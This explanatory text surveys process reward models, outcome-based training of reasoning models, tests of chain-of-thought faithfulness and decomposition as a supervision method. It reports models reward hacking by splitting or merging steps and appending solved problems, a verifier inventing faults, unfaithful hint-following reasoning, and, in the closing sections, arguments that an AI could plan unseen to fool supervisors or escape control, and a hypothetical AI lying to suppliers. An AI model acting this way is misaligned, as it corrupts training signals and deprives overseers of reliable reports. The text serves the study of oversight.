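The PRM trained on these votes found mistakes slightly better than one trained on labels from a checker that had seen the right answer, with an F1 of 67.5 against 66.4. Rahman and colleagues found that knowing the answer led the checker to approve flawed steps in solutions that reached the right answer and to reject sound steps in solutions that didn't.

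Gadetsky and colleagues check a solution using the probabilities an ordinary language model assigns to labels, instead of asking a model for a verdict. They insert a plus sign after each step up to a possible first mistake and a minus sign after the mistake, measure how probable those signs are under the model, and repeat this for other positions. Scoring several solutions together makes the results more reliable, because the earlier ones serve as examples. However, the score can be misleadingly high when every solution in the batch has the same label, so the method has to correct for this. The resulting PRM was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding first mistakes than the same language model scoring solutions one at a time.

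*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) also uses a model's probabilities, but its method requires knowing the right answer. The method measures how far each step moves the model toward that answer and away from a wrong one, and takes less than a fifth of the time and computation that rollouts need.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on an effect that Uesato and colleagues noticed in their ORM. Its reward model writes a judgment on every step and a verdict on the whole solution. Training rewards only the verdict, on the theory that a model has to track the steps to get the verdict right. The step judgments then serve as labels.

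People now often check a sample of the labels instead of writing them all. For *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a model to search for information and answer questions, researchers checked 50 records by hand and agreed with 84% of the model-generated step labels. That agreement rate is reassuring about typical steps, but a sample of 50 could easily miss rare, systematic errors.

### Why many reasoning models learned from final answers

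Better labels didn't make PRMs the main way to train reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned from two automatic checks. One compared the model's answer with an answer key or, for code, ran tests. The other checked that the model put its reasoning and its answer between the proper markers. Neither graded the content of the reasoning. The developers also skipped the usual earlier stage of training on worked examples because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

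The training method compares attempts at the same question. Suppose the model writes 16 solutions and four are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each solution's "advantage" is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. That is about 1.73 for a right solution and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative one less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces a faulty line if the solution ends correctly.

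DeepSeek had tried PRMs early on and given up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the developers found it hard to define a small step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also found that a learned reward led to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. Retraining the PRM to prevent this would have complicated the process.

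Reward hacking affects learned outcome rewards too, but rewards for individual steps open up particular ways to cheat. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward with two parts:

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (verdict on the whole solution)

Suppose a solution gets a failing verdict, worth 0, and one of its four steps is wrong. Its reward is 0.4 times the share of steps judged correct, 0.75, which comes to 0.30. If the model splits the three sound steps into 19 trivial ones, that share rises to 0.95 and the reward to 0.38, though the solution is no better. Models in the experiment learned to do this. Under another formula, which divided the step rewards by the number of steps, they learned to put the whole solution into a single step. Both tricks work because the model being graded decides where its steps begin and end, which a worker can't do in a decomposition with a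 fixed list of subtasks.

The most drastic exploit was to append an unrelated, already solved problem to the solution. The PRM then graded that problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the actual tasks fell almost to zero. The researchers stopped this with strict formatting rules.

With such precautions, PRMs can work as rewards. In the same study, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests after training with a PRM that explained each judgment, compared with 43.9% after training with an answer key. But the reward was only the PRM's overall verdict, so its judgments of individual steps affected training only by influencing that verdict. The PRM from Gadetsky and colleagues also worked better as a reward than one trained on human labels, although it didn't eliminate reward hacking.

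Another approach, from Agrawal and colleagues, uses the PRM only when every attempt at a question fails. In that case the model learns nothing from outcome training, because all the rewards are equal. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the probability that 16 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. When some attempts succeed and others fail, their method relies on the answers alone. They report average accuracy gains of about 20% for a small model and 12% for a larger one.

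The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Posterior GRPO, a method for programming tasks that rewards good reasoning only if the final program is correct, so a model can't make up for a broken program with impressive reasoning.

Training on outcomes also has theoretical support. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that reinforcement learning from outcomes needs essentially no more data than learning from process feedback, provided that the data cover enough of the situations a good model would meet. This suggests that the advantage of step labels in experiments comes from shortcomings in current algorithms, which might one day disappear. However, the proof treats the outcome as the sum of the step rewards. An answer key doesn't provide that sum if sound steps matter for their own sake, since the nonsense about face masks doesn't lower the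 model's reward.

### Solution steps and private reasoning

Both early experiments graded solution steps. R1-Zero and many later models instead write private reasoning before a separate answer, and the answer may include a neat list of steps. A grader of "the reasoning" may therefore be grading either the private reasoning or the steps in the answer, which need different standards.

The fraction problem shows why. Suppose a model writes 5x = 6x − 7 in its private reasoning and gets x = 7. It checks this answer, finds that 7/14 is 1/2, not 2/5, and corrects the line to 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14. It then writes a flawless solution for the reader. The wrong line would have been a defect in that solution, but in the private reasoning it led to a useful check. A rule that labels every step from the first mistake onward as incorrect would apply that label to the check and the correction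 too, and a model trained on those labels might learn to hide its doubts or stop checking.

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested in *ReasonFlux-PRM* whether PRMs built for solution steps could also judge private reasoning. Several PRMs scored 59,000 records of a reasoning model's work, each containing the model's private reasoning and its final response. For each PRM, they trained a smaller model on the 1,000 records it rated highest. Records chosen by a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data gave worse results than randomly chosen ones on all four tests. Records chosen by the strongest PRM gave much better results than random ones. They matched a set chosen by people on one test but fell short of it on the other three.

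When the strongest PRM scored only the final responses, the records it chose gave slightly better results on three of the four tests. On one of these, the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 36.7%, or one extra problem out of 30. This is weak evidence that final responses are better to score. The other PRMs' poor results are stronger evidence that a PRM trained on solutions may not transfer to notes. Zou and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the form of the notes, which branch, return to earlier steps and revise assumptions, whereas final responses run straight from start to finish.

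Their own PRM gives each step of the notes three scores: how closely it resembles the corresponding step of the final response, how sound another model judges it to be, and how well it follows from the previous step. The first score discourages wandering off topic, but it could also penalize a failed attempt that helped the model find the right approach. The second score is meant to offset that penalty.

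Reasoning about open-ended requests, such as requests for advice, may contain no clear mistake to find. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) therefore grades the private reasoning as a whole, rather than step by step, on whether it addresses the considerations that matter for the request.

Shao and colleagues, at DeepSeek, returned to grading the final product. A mathematical proof has no final number to check, so they trained a verifier model to read a finished proof, list its faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. This score was the main part of the reward for a model that writes proofs. The rest depended on how honestly and accurately that model assessed its own proof. The reward did not depend on any private reasoning that came before the proof.

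At first, the verifier's reward depended only on whether its score for a proof matched the mathematicians' score, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. The researchers added a second model to check that the faults were real and justified the score. The second model's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

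In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large amount of computation to write and check proofs.

DeepSeek trained the full version of DeepSeek-R1 with rewards that treated its private reasoning in different ways. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the reward for helpfulness considered only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The reward for harmlessness covered the reasoning as well. A third reward favored reasoning that stayed in one language, because R1-Zero had tended to mix English and Chinese. This last reward made the reasoning easier to read but made the model slightly worse at its tasks.

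## What each step can see: separate contexts and a single context

The two records about The Shins and Paramore differ in what the model could read at each step, and the same is true of the two procedures in general. Let V(s) stand for the visible inputs of a piece of text s, meaning everything in the context when the model begins to write s. The question q includes the answer choices and anything else the user wrote. Leaving aside general instructions and worked examples, a chain of thought with steps x₁, …, xₙ and final answer a has these visible inputs:

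- Each step: V(xₜ) = {q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁}
- Final answer: V(a) = {q, x₁, …, xₙ}

Every step adds to the set, and nothing leaves it. A factored system has these:

- Split: V(q₁, …, qₖ) = {q}
- Each sub-answer: V(aᵢ) = {qᵢ}
- Final answer: V(a) = {q, (q₁, a₁), …, (qₖ, aₖ)}

When the model answers a subquestion, it can use that subquestion and what it learned in training, but not q or the other sub-answers.

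An earlier answer can still reach a later subquestion if it is copied into that subquestion's text. In the version Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested, the model rewrites its remaining subquestions to include the answers they depend on. Any information that passes from one sub-answer to another therefore appears in the wording of a subquestion, where a supervisor can read it.

These sets contain what could have influenced a piece of text. A model may ignore most of its context, so finding a remark in V(s) doesn't show that the model used it. But if the remark is missing from V(s), the model can't have used it directly when writing s.

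### What a context holds besides text

When a transformer processes a token, each layer computes activations, which are long lists of numbers that the model can use when processing later tokens. The activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it, so they don't add to the inputs a step can see. But they may hold conclusions the model has drawn from the text without writing them down.

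Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme in advance when writing a couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations at the line break represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. Changing those activations at the line break changed the ending, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

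A model's verdict can also be predictable from its activations before it starts reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave yes-or-no questions to five fairly small models and trained simple classifiers on the activations at the last token before the chain of thought. On three of the four tasks, given one question the model would later answer "yes" and one it would answer "no", the classifiers could usually tell them apart more than 90% of the time. They did worse on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in two large reasoning models, with a wider gap between activations and text on easy questions than on hard ones.

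Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations toward the opposite answer while the models wrote. The models often changed their answers, and some wrote false claims that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. An answer that has not yet been stated can therefore change the written steps as well as the final choice.

A separate call receives only the text that the program copies into it, not the activations that produced that text. If an earlier call had reached the answer No without writing it, this could affect the final call only through the wording of a subquestion or sub-answer. Within each call, the model can still compute things it doesn't write. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its activations represented Texas as an intermediate step toward "Austin", although it never wrote "Texas".

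### Following a hint through both procedures

Suppose the user adds "I think the answer is No" to the question about The Shins and Paramore, whose right answer is Yes. The hint is now part of q.

| What the model writes | Is the hint visible in a single context? | Is the hint visible with separate calls? |
|---|---|---|
| The subquestions | Yes | Yes |
| The date for The Shins | Yes | Only if the subquestion repeats it |
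| The date for Paramore | Yes | Only if the subquestion repeats it |
| The final choice | Yes | Yes |

In the single context, the hint could lead the model to write that Paramore was formed in 1994 and conclude No. The reasoning would be consistent and wouldn't mention the hint, so a grader who didn't know the date would have no reason to object. A separate call might also return 1994, but if the subquestion doesn't repeat the hint, the hint wouldn't have made that mistake any more likely.

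The hint can still affect the calls that split the question and combine the answers, so it could cause a bad split or a final choice that contradicts the dates. A grader could catch either error from the log without knowing anything about the bands.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how a user's hint changed an intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer as 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one.

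A call that received only the cosine question would have had neither the 4 nor the 5, but it would still have been unable to do the calculation. In a version without the hint, the model apparently guessed and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. Isolation can remove a hint's influence without giving the model knowledge it lacks. The researchers chose these cases because their method worked on them, and the method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the cases don't show how common such reasoning is.

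### Testing whether an answer depends on the reasoning

Most studies of faithfulness change the reasoning or the question and check whether the answer changes, rather than tracing activations. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe two such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

In the truncation test, researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and have the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer with none of the reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably didn't determine the answer.

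In the corruption test, researchers put a mistake into one step, let the model write the rest and then ask for the answer. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the answer choices, and picked 4.67%. The mistake changed the answer, so the model was using the written steps.

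Turpin and colleagues introduced a third test in 2023. Researchers add misleading information to the context, such as a wrong suggestion from the user, which the model is unlikely to mention. They measure how much accuracy falls and check whether the model mentions the information in its reasoning. If accuracy falls and the model doesn't mention it, the written steps omit something that affected the answer.

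Lanham and colleagues found that a chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary science questions. They also reworded the reasoning to test whether the model was hiding information in its phrasing, and replaced it with rows of dots to test whether the extra computation alone helped. They found no sign of either. They treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that the reasoning is faithful.

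### An experiment that separates format from isolation

A factored system differs from an ordinary chain of thought in two ways. It writes its reasoning as subquestions and answers, and it answers each subquestion in a separate context. If it does better on a test of faithfulness, either difference could be the reason.

To separate the effects of format and isolation, Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a third method, in which the model writes subquestions and answers in a single context, as in the record about The Shins. Comparing this method with a chain of thought mostly shows the effect of format, and comparing it with the factored system mostly shows the effect of isolation. The second comparison also includes a difference in order, because the factored system begins with a list of subquestions, while in the third method the model writes and answers them one at a time.

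They used one model, built on the same base model as Claude 1.3 and trained with human feedback to be helpful. It answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets, 1,200 in total:

- HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. The researchers kept only the yes-or-no questions, such as whether two bands had the same number of members.
- StrategyQA, whose questions have reasoning steps that the reader must infer.
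- OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.
- TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

Every method used the same 14 questions as worked examples, with the reasoning rewritten in that method's format. The researchers sampled five outputs at a time and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The hint test added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer but asked for the model's own view. Another test arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always A, then counted only questions for which A was wrong. The reasoning that the researchers checked almost never mentioned either influence.

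| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by corrupted reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Truncation score (higher if the model needs more of the reasoning) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong hint | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Accuracy lost when the examples' answer is always A | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | None (a gain of 2.1 points) |

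The middle column shows that, in the corruption test, writing subquestions in one context accounts for 19.1 of the 24 points that separate the chain of thought from the factored system. In the truncation test, nearly all of the change came when the subquestions were answered in separate contexts.

The hint test gives the clearest evidence for using separate contexts. Answering subquestions in one context made the model more vulnerable to the hint than an ordinary chain of thought did, and answering them in separate contexts reduced the loss by more than two thirds. A model that saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning lost 16.6 points, less than with either single-context method. The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain because two of the four question sets offered only two choices, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues think probably skewed the results for those sets.

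The remaining loss of 9.2 points is consistent with the hint being visible to the first and last calls. The experiment didn't remove the hint from one call at a time, so it can't show how much of the loss came from each call.

The "always A" test showed no clear difference between the three methods. The researchers attribute the factored system's small gain to noise. Excluding questions whose right answer was A also removed half of each two-choice set. The model without reasoning lost 7.1 points, so the test did induce some bias, but all three methods were fairly robust to it.

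### The price of isolation

The factored system was 3.8 points less accurate than answering subquestions in one context, a difference of about 46 questions out of 1,200. The single-context method was only 0.4 points less accurate than chain of thought, or about five questions. Most of the factored system's loss in accuracy relative to chain of thought therefore seems to come from separating the contexts. The factored system still did better on average than worked examples without reasoning, which scored 79.7%.

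| Question set | Examples without reasoning | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| StrategyQA | 79.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |

On OpenBookQA, the factored system did worse than a model that wrote no reasoning. Many elementary science questions may need little splitting, so factoring them could lose context without making them much easier.

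The context that carries a misleading hint also carries useful information. In a question about planets, "How heavy is Mercury?" is clear, but a fresh call that sees only this subquestion might answer with the density of the metal. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the model write subquestions that made no sense on their own, get no answer, and repeat them instead of fixing them. Sometimes the sub-answers supported more than one choice, and the model picked one without explaining why.

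The loss of accuracy may be worthwhile if wrong hints are common. Subtracting the losses from the hint test gives an accuracy of 64.7% for the chain of thought and 72.6% for the factored system when every question comes with a wrong hint. If a share h of questions has a wrong hint and the rest have none, the two methods are equally accurate when

86.0 − 21.3h = 81.8 − 9.2h

This gives h ≈ 0.35, below which the chain of thought is right more often. The calculation leaves out correct hints, which would probably help a method that is more easily swayed. It also covers only accuracy, and a supervisor might accept lower accuracy in return for errors that are easier to find.

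Better splitting could reduce this drawback. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares model-written splits with reference versions and concludes that a model with 72 billion parameters can often write usable splits, while weaker models are less reliable. Another option is to give the final call more freedom. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025), the prompt for that call includes the whole problem and allows the model to correct mistakes in the sub-answers. This could correct a wrong answer about Mercury, but it would also let a hint in the problem override a correct date.

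Lost context can look like an improvement in faithfulness. In another test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had users introduce themselves and their views before asking about philosophy, politics or language research. A model that ignored those views would disagree with the user about 50% of the time. The factored system disagreed 14.7% of the time, compared with 4.7% for chain of thought and 5.2% for subquestions in one context. The researchers didn't consider this clear evidence of greater faithfulness, because the factored system had probably just left the user's views out of its subquestions, and because the models had often discussed those views openly in their reasoning.

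### What the tests can establish

The tests measure how answers change when the text changes. They don't compare the reasoning with the computation that produced the answer, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to that computation. They therefore infer from several indirect signs that decomposition makes reasoning more faithful.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish three properties that faithful reasoning should have. It should contain enough information to determine the answer (sufficiency), include everything in the prompt that affected the answer (completeness), and influence the answer (necessity). The corruption test mainly checks necessity and the hint test mainly checks completeness, so reasoning can pass one and fail the other. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also separates whether the answer depends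 on the reasoning from whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

Agreement between the sub-answers and the final answer is weak evidence that the sub-answers were necessary. With 1996 and 2004 in its context, the final call may answer Yes by comparing the dates or by recalling which band is older. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes the general point that a model can reach an answer that matches its intermediate results by a shortcut from the original input. To tell whether the final call used the dates, a researcher could change 2004 to 1994 and run it again. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) calls it stepwise reasoning if the model follows the altered step, here by answering No, and skip-step reasoning if it goes back to the original question and still answers Yes. The final call can go back because its input includes q, which an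 isolated sub-answer call doesn't receive.

Skipping back is sometimes the better behavior. A model that has learned that Paramore was formed in 2004 should disregard a record that gives 1994, but the corruption test would count its correct answer as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Cox and colleagues describe the same conflict. Some of the difference between 9.6% and 33.6% may therefore reflect a greater tendency to accept false statements, which isn't clearly an advantage.

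The factored system apparently did not always rely on its sub-answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer, but the model changed its answer in only 33.6% of all corrupted samples. Even if all the changed answers came from the samples with those errors, it did so in only about half of the cases where it should have.

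Other studies have found more basic problems with dependence tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) adjusted a measure from Lanham and colleagues to account for models' tendency to favor certain answer choices. The adjusted measure tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), so it may partly measure how capable a model is.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared a related test with people's judgments of whether reasoning was faithful. The test removes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes. Given one faithful and one unfaithful record, it scored the faithful one higher only about 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A plausible explanation is that a model that has solved a problem can work out the missing step again,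 while a model justifying a predetermined answer depends more on the exact text. People's judgments aren't a direct record of the computation either, but this result makes it risky to assume that reasoning is more faithful when the answer depends more on the written steps.

These objections matter less for the hint test, which doesn't reward a model for accepting planted mistakes. A smaller loss of accuracy on that test shows that the hint had less influence, which should happen when each step has access to fewer inputs, but it doesn't show that the model disclosed the hint's influence.

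### Evidence from newer models

The model in the 2023 experiment is several generations old and was not a reasoning model. No one appears to have published a repeat of the full three-way comparison on reasoning models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have run similar tests on newer models' chains of thought, but these don't show what separate contexts would change. They include step-level tests of 16 leading models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) and hint tests of DeepSeek-R1 in *Lie to Me* (2026).

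Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. They rebuilt the factored method for three newer models and tested it on 100 questions designed to reveal social bias. For each piece of information in a question, such as a person's age, they measured how much changing it affected the answer and how often the explanation mentioned it as a reason. A correlation of 1 between the two would mean that the explanations most often cited the information that most affected the answer.

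| Model | Correlation with the standard method | Correlation with separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.781 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.717 |

All three changes are in the expected direction, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that any of them could be noise. On a second measure, which tests whether an explanation helps another model predict answers to altered questions, separate calls did slightly better for the two Qwen models and worse for Gemma. The study had no version with subquestions in one context, so it can't separate the effect of the subquestion format from the effect of isolation. It offers weak support for the 2023 result.

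Luo and colleagues also point out that the call that writes the subquestions still receives the full question. Their own method removes information from the question. The model first answers with an explanation, and a second model deletes whatever the explanation didn't cite as a reason for the answer. The first model then answers the shortened question in a new context. If the explanation about The Shins never mentioned the user's opinion, the method would delete "I think the answer is No", so it couldn't influence any later call. Combining this method with separate calls gave the highest correlations for the two Qwen models, 0.890 and 0.843, though again with overlapping ranges. The method depends on the second model correctly identifying the reasons the explanation cited.

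Jia and colleagues restrict inputs inside a single context instead. In one version of their method, the final answer's tokens can't draw directly on the prompt while training updates the weights, which encourages the model to rely on its reasoning. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. It mentioned them much more often with the restriction.

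This reverses the arrangement in a factored system, where the model writes the sub-answers without seeing the original question but sees it in the final call. Here the reasoning has full access to the question, and only the answer lacks direct access. The answer can still depend on the activations behind the reasoning, which the model computed with the hint in its context, so the hint could affect the answer without appearing in the text.

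## What supervising a decomposition leaves unseen

The log of a factored system shows what each call received and returned, but not how the model got from one to the other. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, objects that each printed step is therefore the outcome of thinking that nobody saw. He writes that, seen this way, calling the whole system "process-based" is "almost a shell game".

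His example is a project to make cheaper lidar for cars, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. An AI receives this goal and alternates between thinking and printing:

1. It thinks, out of sight.
2. It prints step 1, which is to list the technical approaches to lidar and the parts each one needs.
3. It thinks again.
4. It prints step 1.1, which is to search every paper and patent on the subject and group them by approach.
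5. It thinks some more, prints step 1.1.1, and so on.

Occasionally, a supervisor picks one of the AI's printed steps at random, compares it with other steps the AI might have proposed, and uses the result as a training signal.

The supervisor grades line 2 without knowing what happened in line 1, which is outcome supervision on a smaller scale. The AI could have used line 1 to work out how to get around its supervisors and then printed whatever would help. Someone who reads only the printed steps would still see an orderly process, in which the AI seems to do in line 3 what it announced in line 2. Byrnes complains that the method mixes a plan for what people do during training with a hope that the printed steps are the only process going on.

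Ought concedes that every neural network learns from outcomes to some extent, because training sets the weights in every layer to whatever makes the whole network work well. Decomposing a task can make the unseen parts smaller but can't remove them.

### Small pieces and advance judgement

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who set out Ought's case for process-based systems, want to keep each unseen piece small. People can more easily tell what a component is doing if it does little hidden computation and has little hidden memory. The two worry most about models that can hide extensive knowledge, comparable to new branches of science that people couldn't follow. A call that only checks whether one paper describes a randomised trial has little capacity for such hidden knowledge.

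Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, accepts much larger unseen pieces of work. Byrnes reports his view that supervision would still be process-based if an AI brainstormed for five hours in a way nobody could follow and then proposed sending an email. During those hours the AI could use a stored copy of the web but must have no live internet access or contact with people. A supervisor would then judge the email before anyone sent it, and training would use that judgement to adjust only the thinking since the previous step. This version later became known as myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA).

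Suppose the lidar AI proposes to email suppliers while posing as a large carmaker, and the suppliers reply with low prices. Training that rewards low prices makes such lies more common, even if nobody notices them. Under Karnofsky's rule, the supervisor grades the email before the prices arrive, so the lie's success can't raise the reward. The AI gains from lying only if the email looks good to the supervisor.

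The two approaches protect against different failures:

| Possible failure | Small unseen pieces | Confinement, with each step judged in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards a harmful action because it worked | No protection if the final result still sets the reward | Prevents this, because the grade comes before the result |
| The model works out a long plan in secret during one step | Leaves less room for it | Allows it, though the model can't act on the plan while confined |
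| A step looks better to the supervisor than it is | A small step is often easier to check | Training favours such steps unless the checks are careful |

Byrnes agrees that Karnofsky's version solves the problem in the first row. He also accepts that fooling a supervisor about a single step is much less dangerous than seizing power in the outside world.

Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree about what the hours of brainstorming would teach a model. Setting its own subgoals, inventing strategies, keeping track of what confuses it and predicting what supervisors will approve all help a model produce better proposals. Byrnes expects a capable model to acquire some longer-term goals as well. The same skills would then help it plan to escape human control, and if it first acted on such a plan after long good behaviour, a bad grade would come too late. Karnofsky thinks this is noticeably less likely when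 training never rewards unintended results. Both positions rest on argument rather than experiments.

A developer could combine the two approaches by judging small steps in advance. Byrnes says he would stop worrying about secret plans if the AI did very little thinking between printed steps, but would then doubt that the AI could do much useful work.

### How much fits inside one subtask

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines one way to measure the unseen part. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between two points that people can read, where each operation needs the result of the one before. An operation can combine only two numbers, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds (four sums, then two, then one), and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds.

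For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the researchers calculated an upper limit on the depth of producing one token from a context of T tokens:

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

With the longest context the model accepts, a call can carry out a chain of up to 11,662 unseen operations for each token. The context adds only 340 of these, so giving the call more to read hardly lengthens the chain.

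Which text the supervisor reads matters much more. The definition lets the user decide which points count as readable. If every token counts, the limit stays at 11,662 however long the subtask takes. But if a call writes 10,000 tokens of private reasoning and the supervisor reads only the sub-answer, the unseen chain can run through all 10,000 tokens, and the limit rises to about 117 million. With 100 tokens of private reasoning, it would be about 1.2 million. These figures are upper limits on what the model could do in sequence, and they don't show that it does anything worth hiding.

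Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) apply a similar measure to whole AI systems in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. A group of agents that exchange only text has no greater depth than a single pass through the model. If they exchanged activations instead, depth would add up along the longest chain of exchanges, and splitting the work into separate calls would no longer limit unseen computation.

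Depth per token has grown slowly. It doesn't exceed 17,000 in any open model that reasons in text. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth per token of its current leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have mostly increased sequential computation by having models write more reasoning, and a supervisor who reads only sub-answers doesn't see that extra text.

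The amount of work that one call or one agent can do has grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes as the time people need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

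If a 40-hour project is split into subtasks that would each take a person five minutes, a supervisor has 480 results to check. With subtasks that would each take a working day, there are five. If one agent does the whole project, the supervisor can check only the final result, which is the same as outcome supervision.

Better models therefore make bigger subtasks tempting, and smaller ones may not improve performance enough to outweigh that temptation. Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Cutting half-hour subtasks into two-minute ones would give a supervisor 15 times as many results to inspect, but it might not make the model much more reliable. This is only a rough guide, because the tasks Fithian analysed were separate software tasks rather than parts of one project.

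### When the final score trains every part

Small subtasks help a supervisor only if their outputs mean what they appear to mean. Training can undermine this when it adjusts every part of a system to raise one overall score.

Ought's main example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without anyone giving it the rules. It has three networks. The first turns the position on the board into an internal state, the second takes a state and a possible move and predicts the next state, and the third takes a state and estimates how good it is and which moves are promising. Training adjusts all three together so that they lead to winning moves and are consistent with one another, but nothing requires an internal state to correspond to a board position a person would recognise. According to Ought, the three networks may be no more than functions that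 predict good moves when chained together, even though the second looks like a model of how the game works.

The same thing could happen with the question about The Shins and Paramore. If each of the two date calls added ten years, they would return 2006 for The Shins and 2014 for Paramore, and the last call would compare those dates and still choose Yes. A reward for the final choice would therefore not train the model to return the true dates.

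WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions, is Ought's example of a mixture of process-based and outcome-based supervision. In a fully process-based version, people would separately demonstrate or grade each step, including writing a search query, picking out relevant extracts and summarising them. Ought describes WebGPT as learning which queries led to highly rated final answers instead of imitating people's queries. Such a system might learn to search for "benefits of iron supplements" because the query brings up confident pages, which lead to answers that raters like. That query would raise ratings but be a poor way to find out whether the supplements are harmful.

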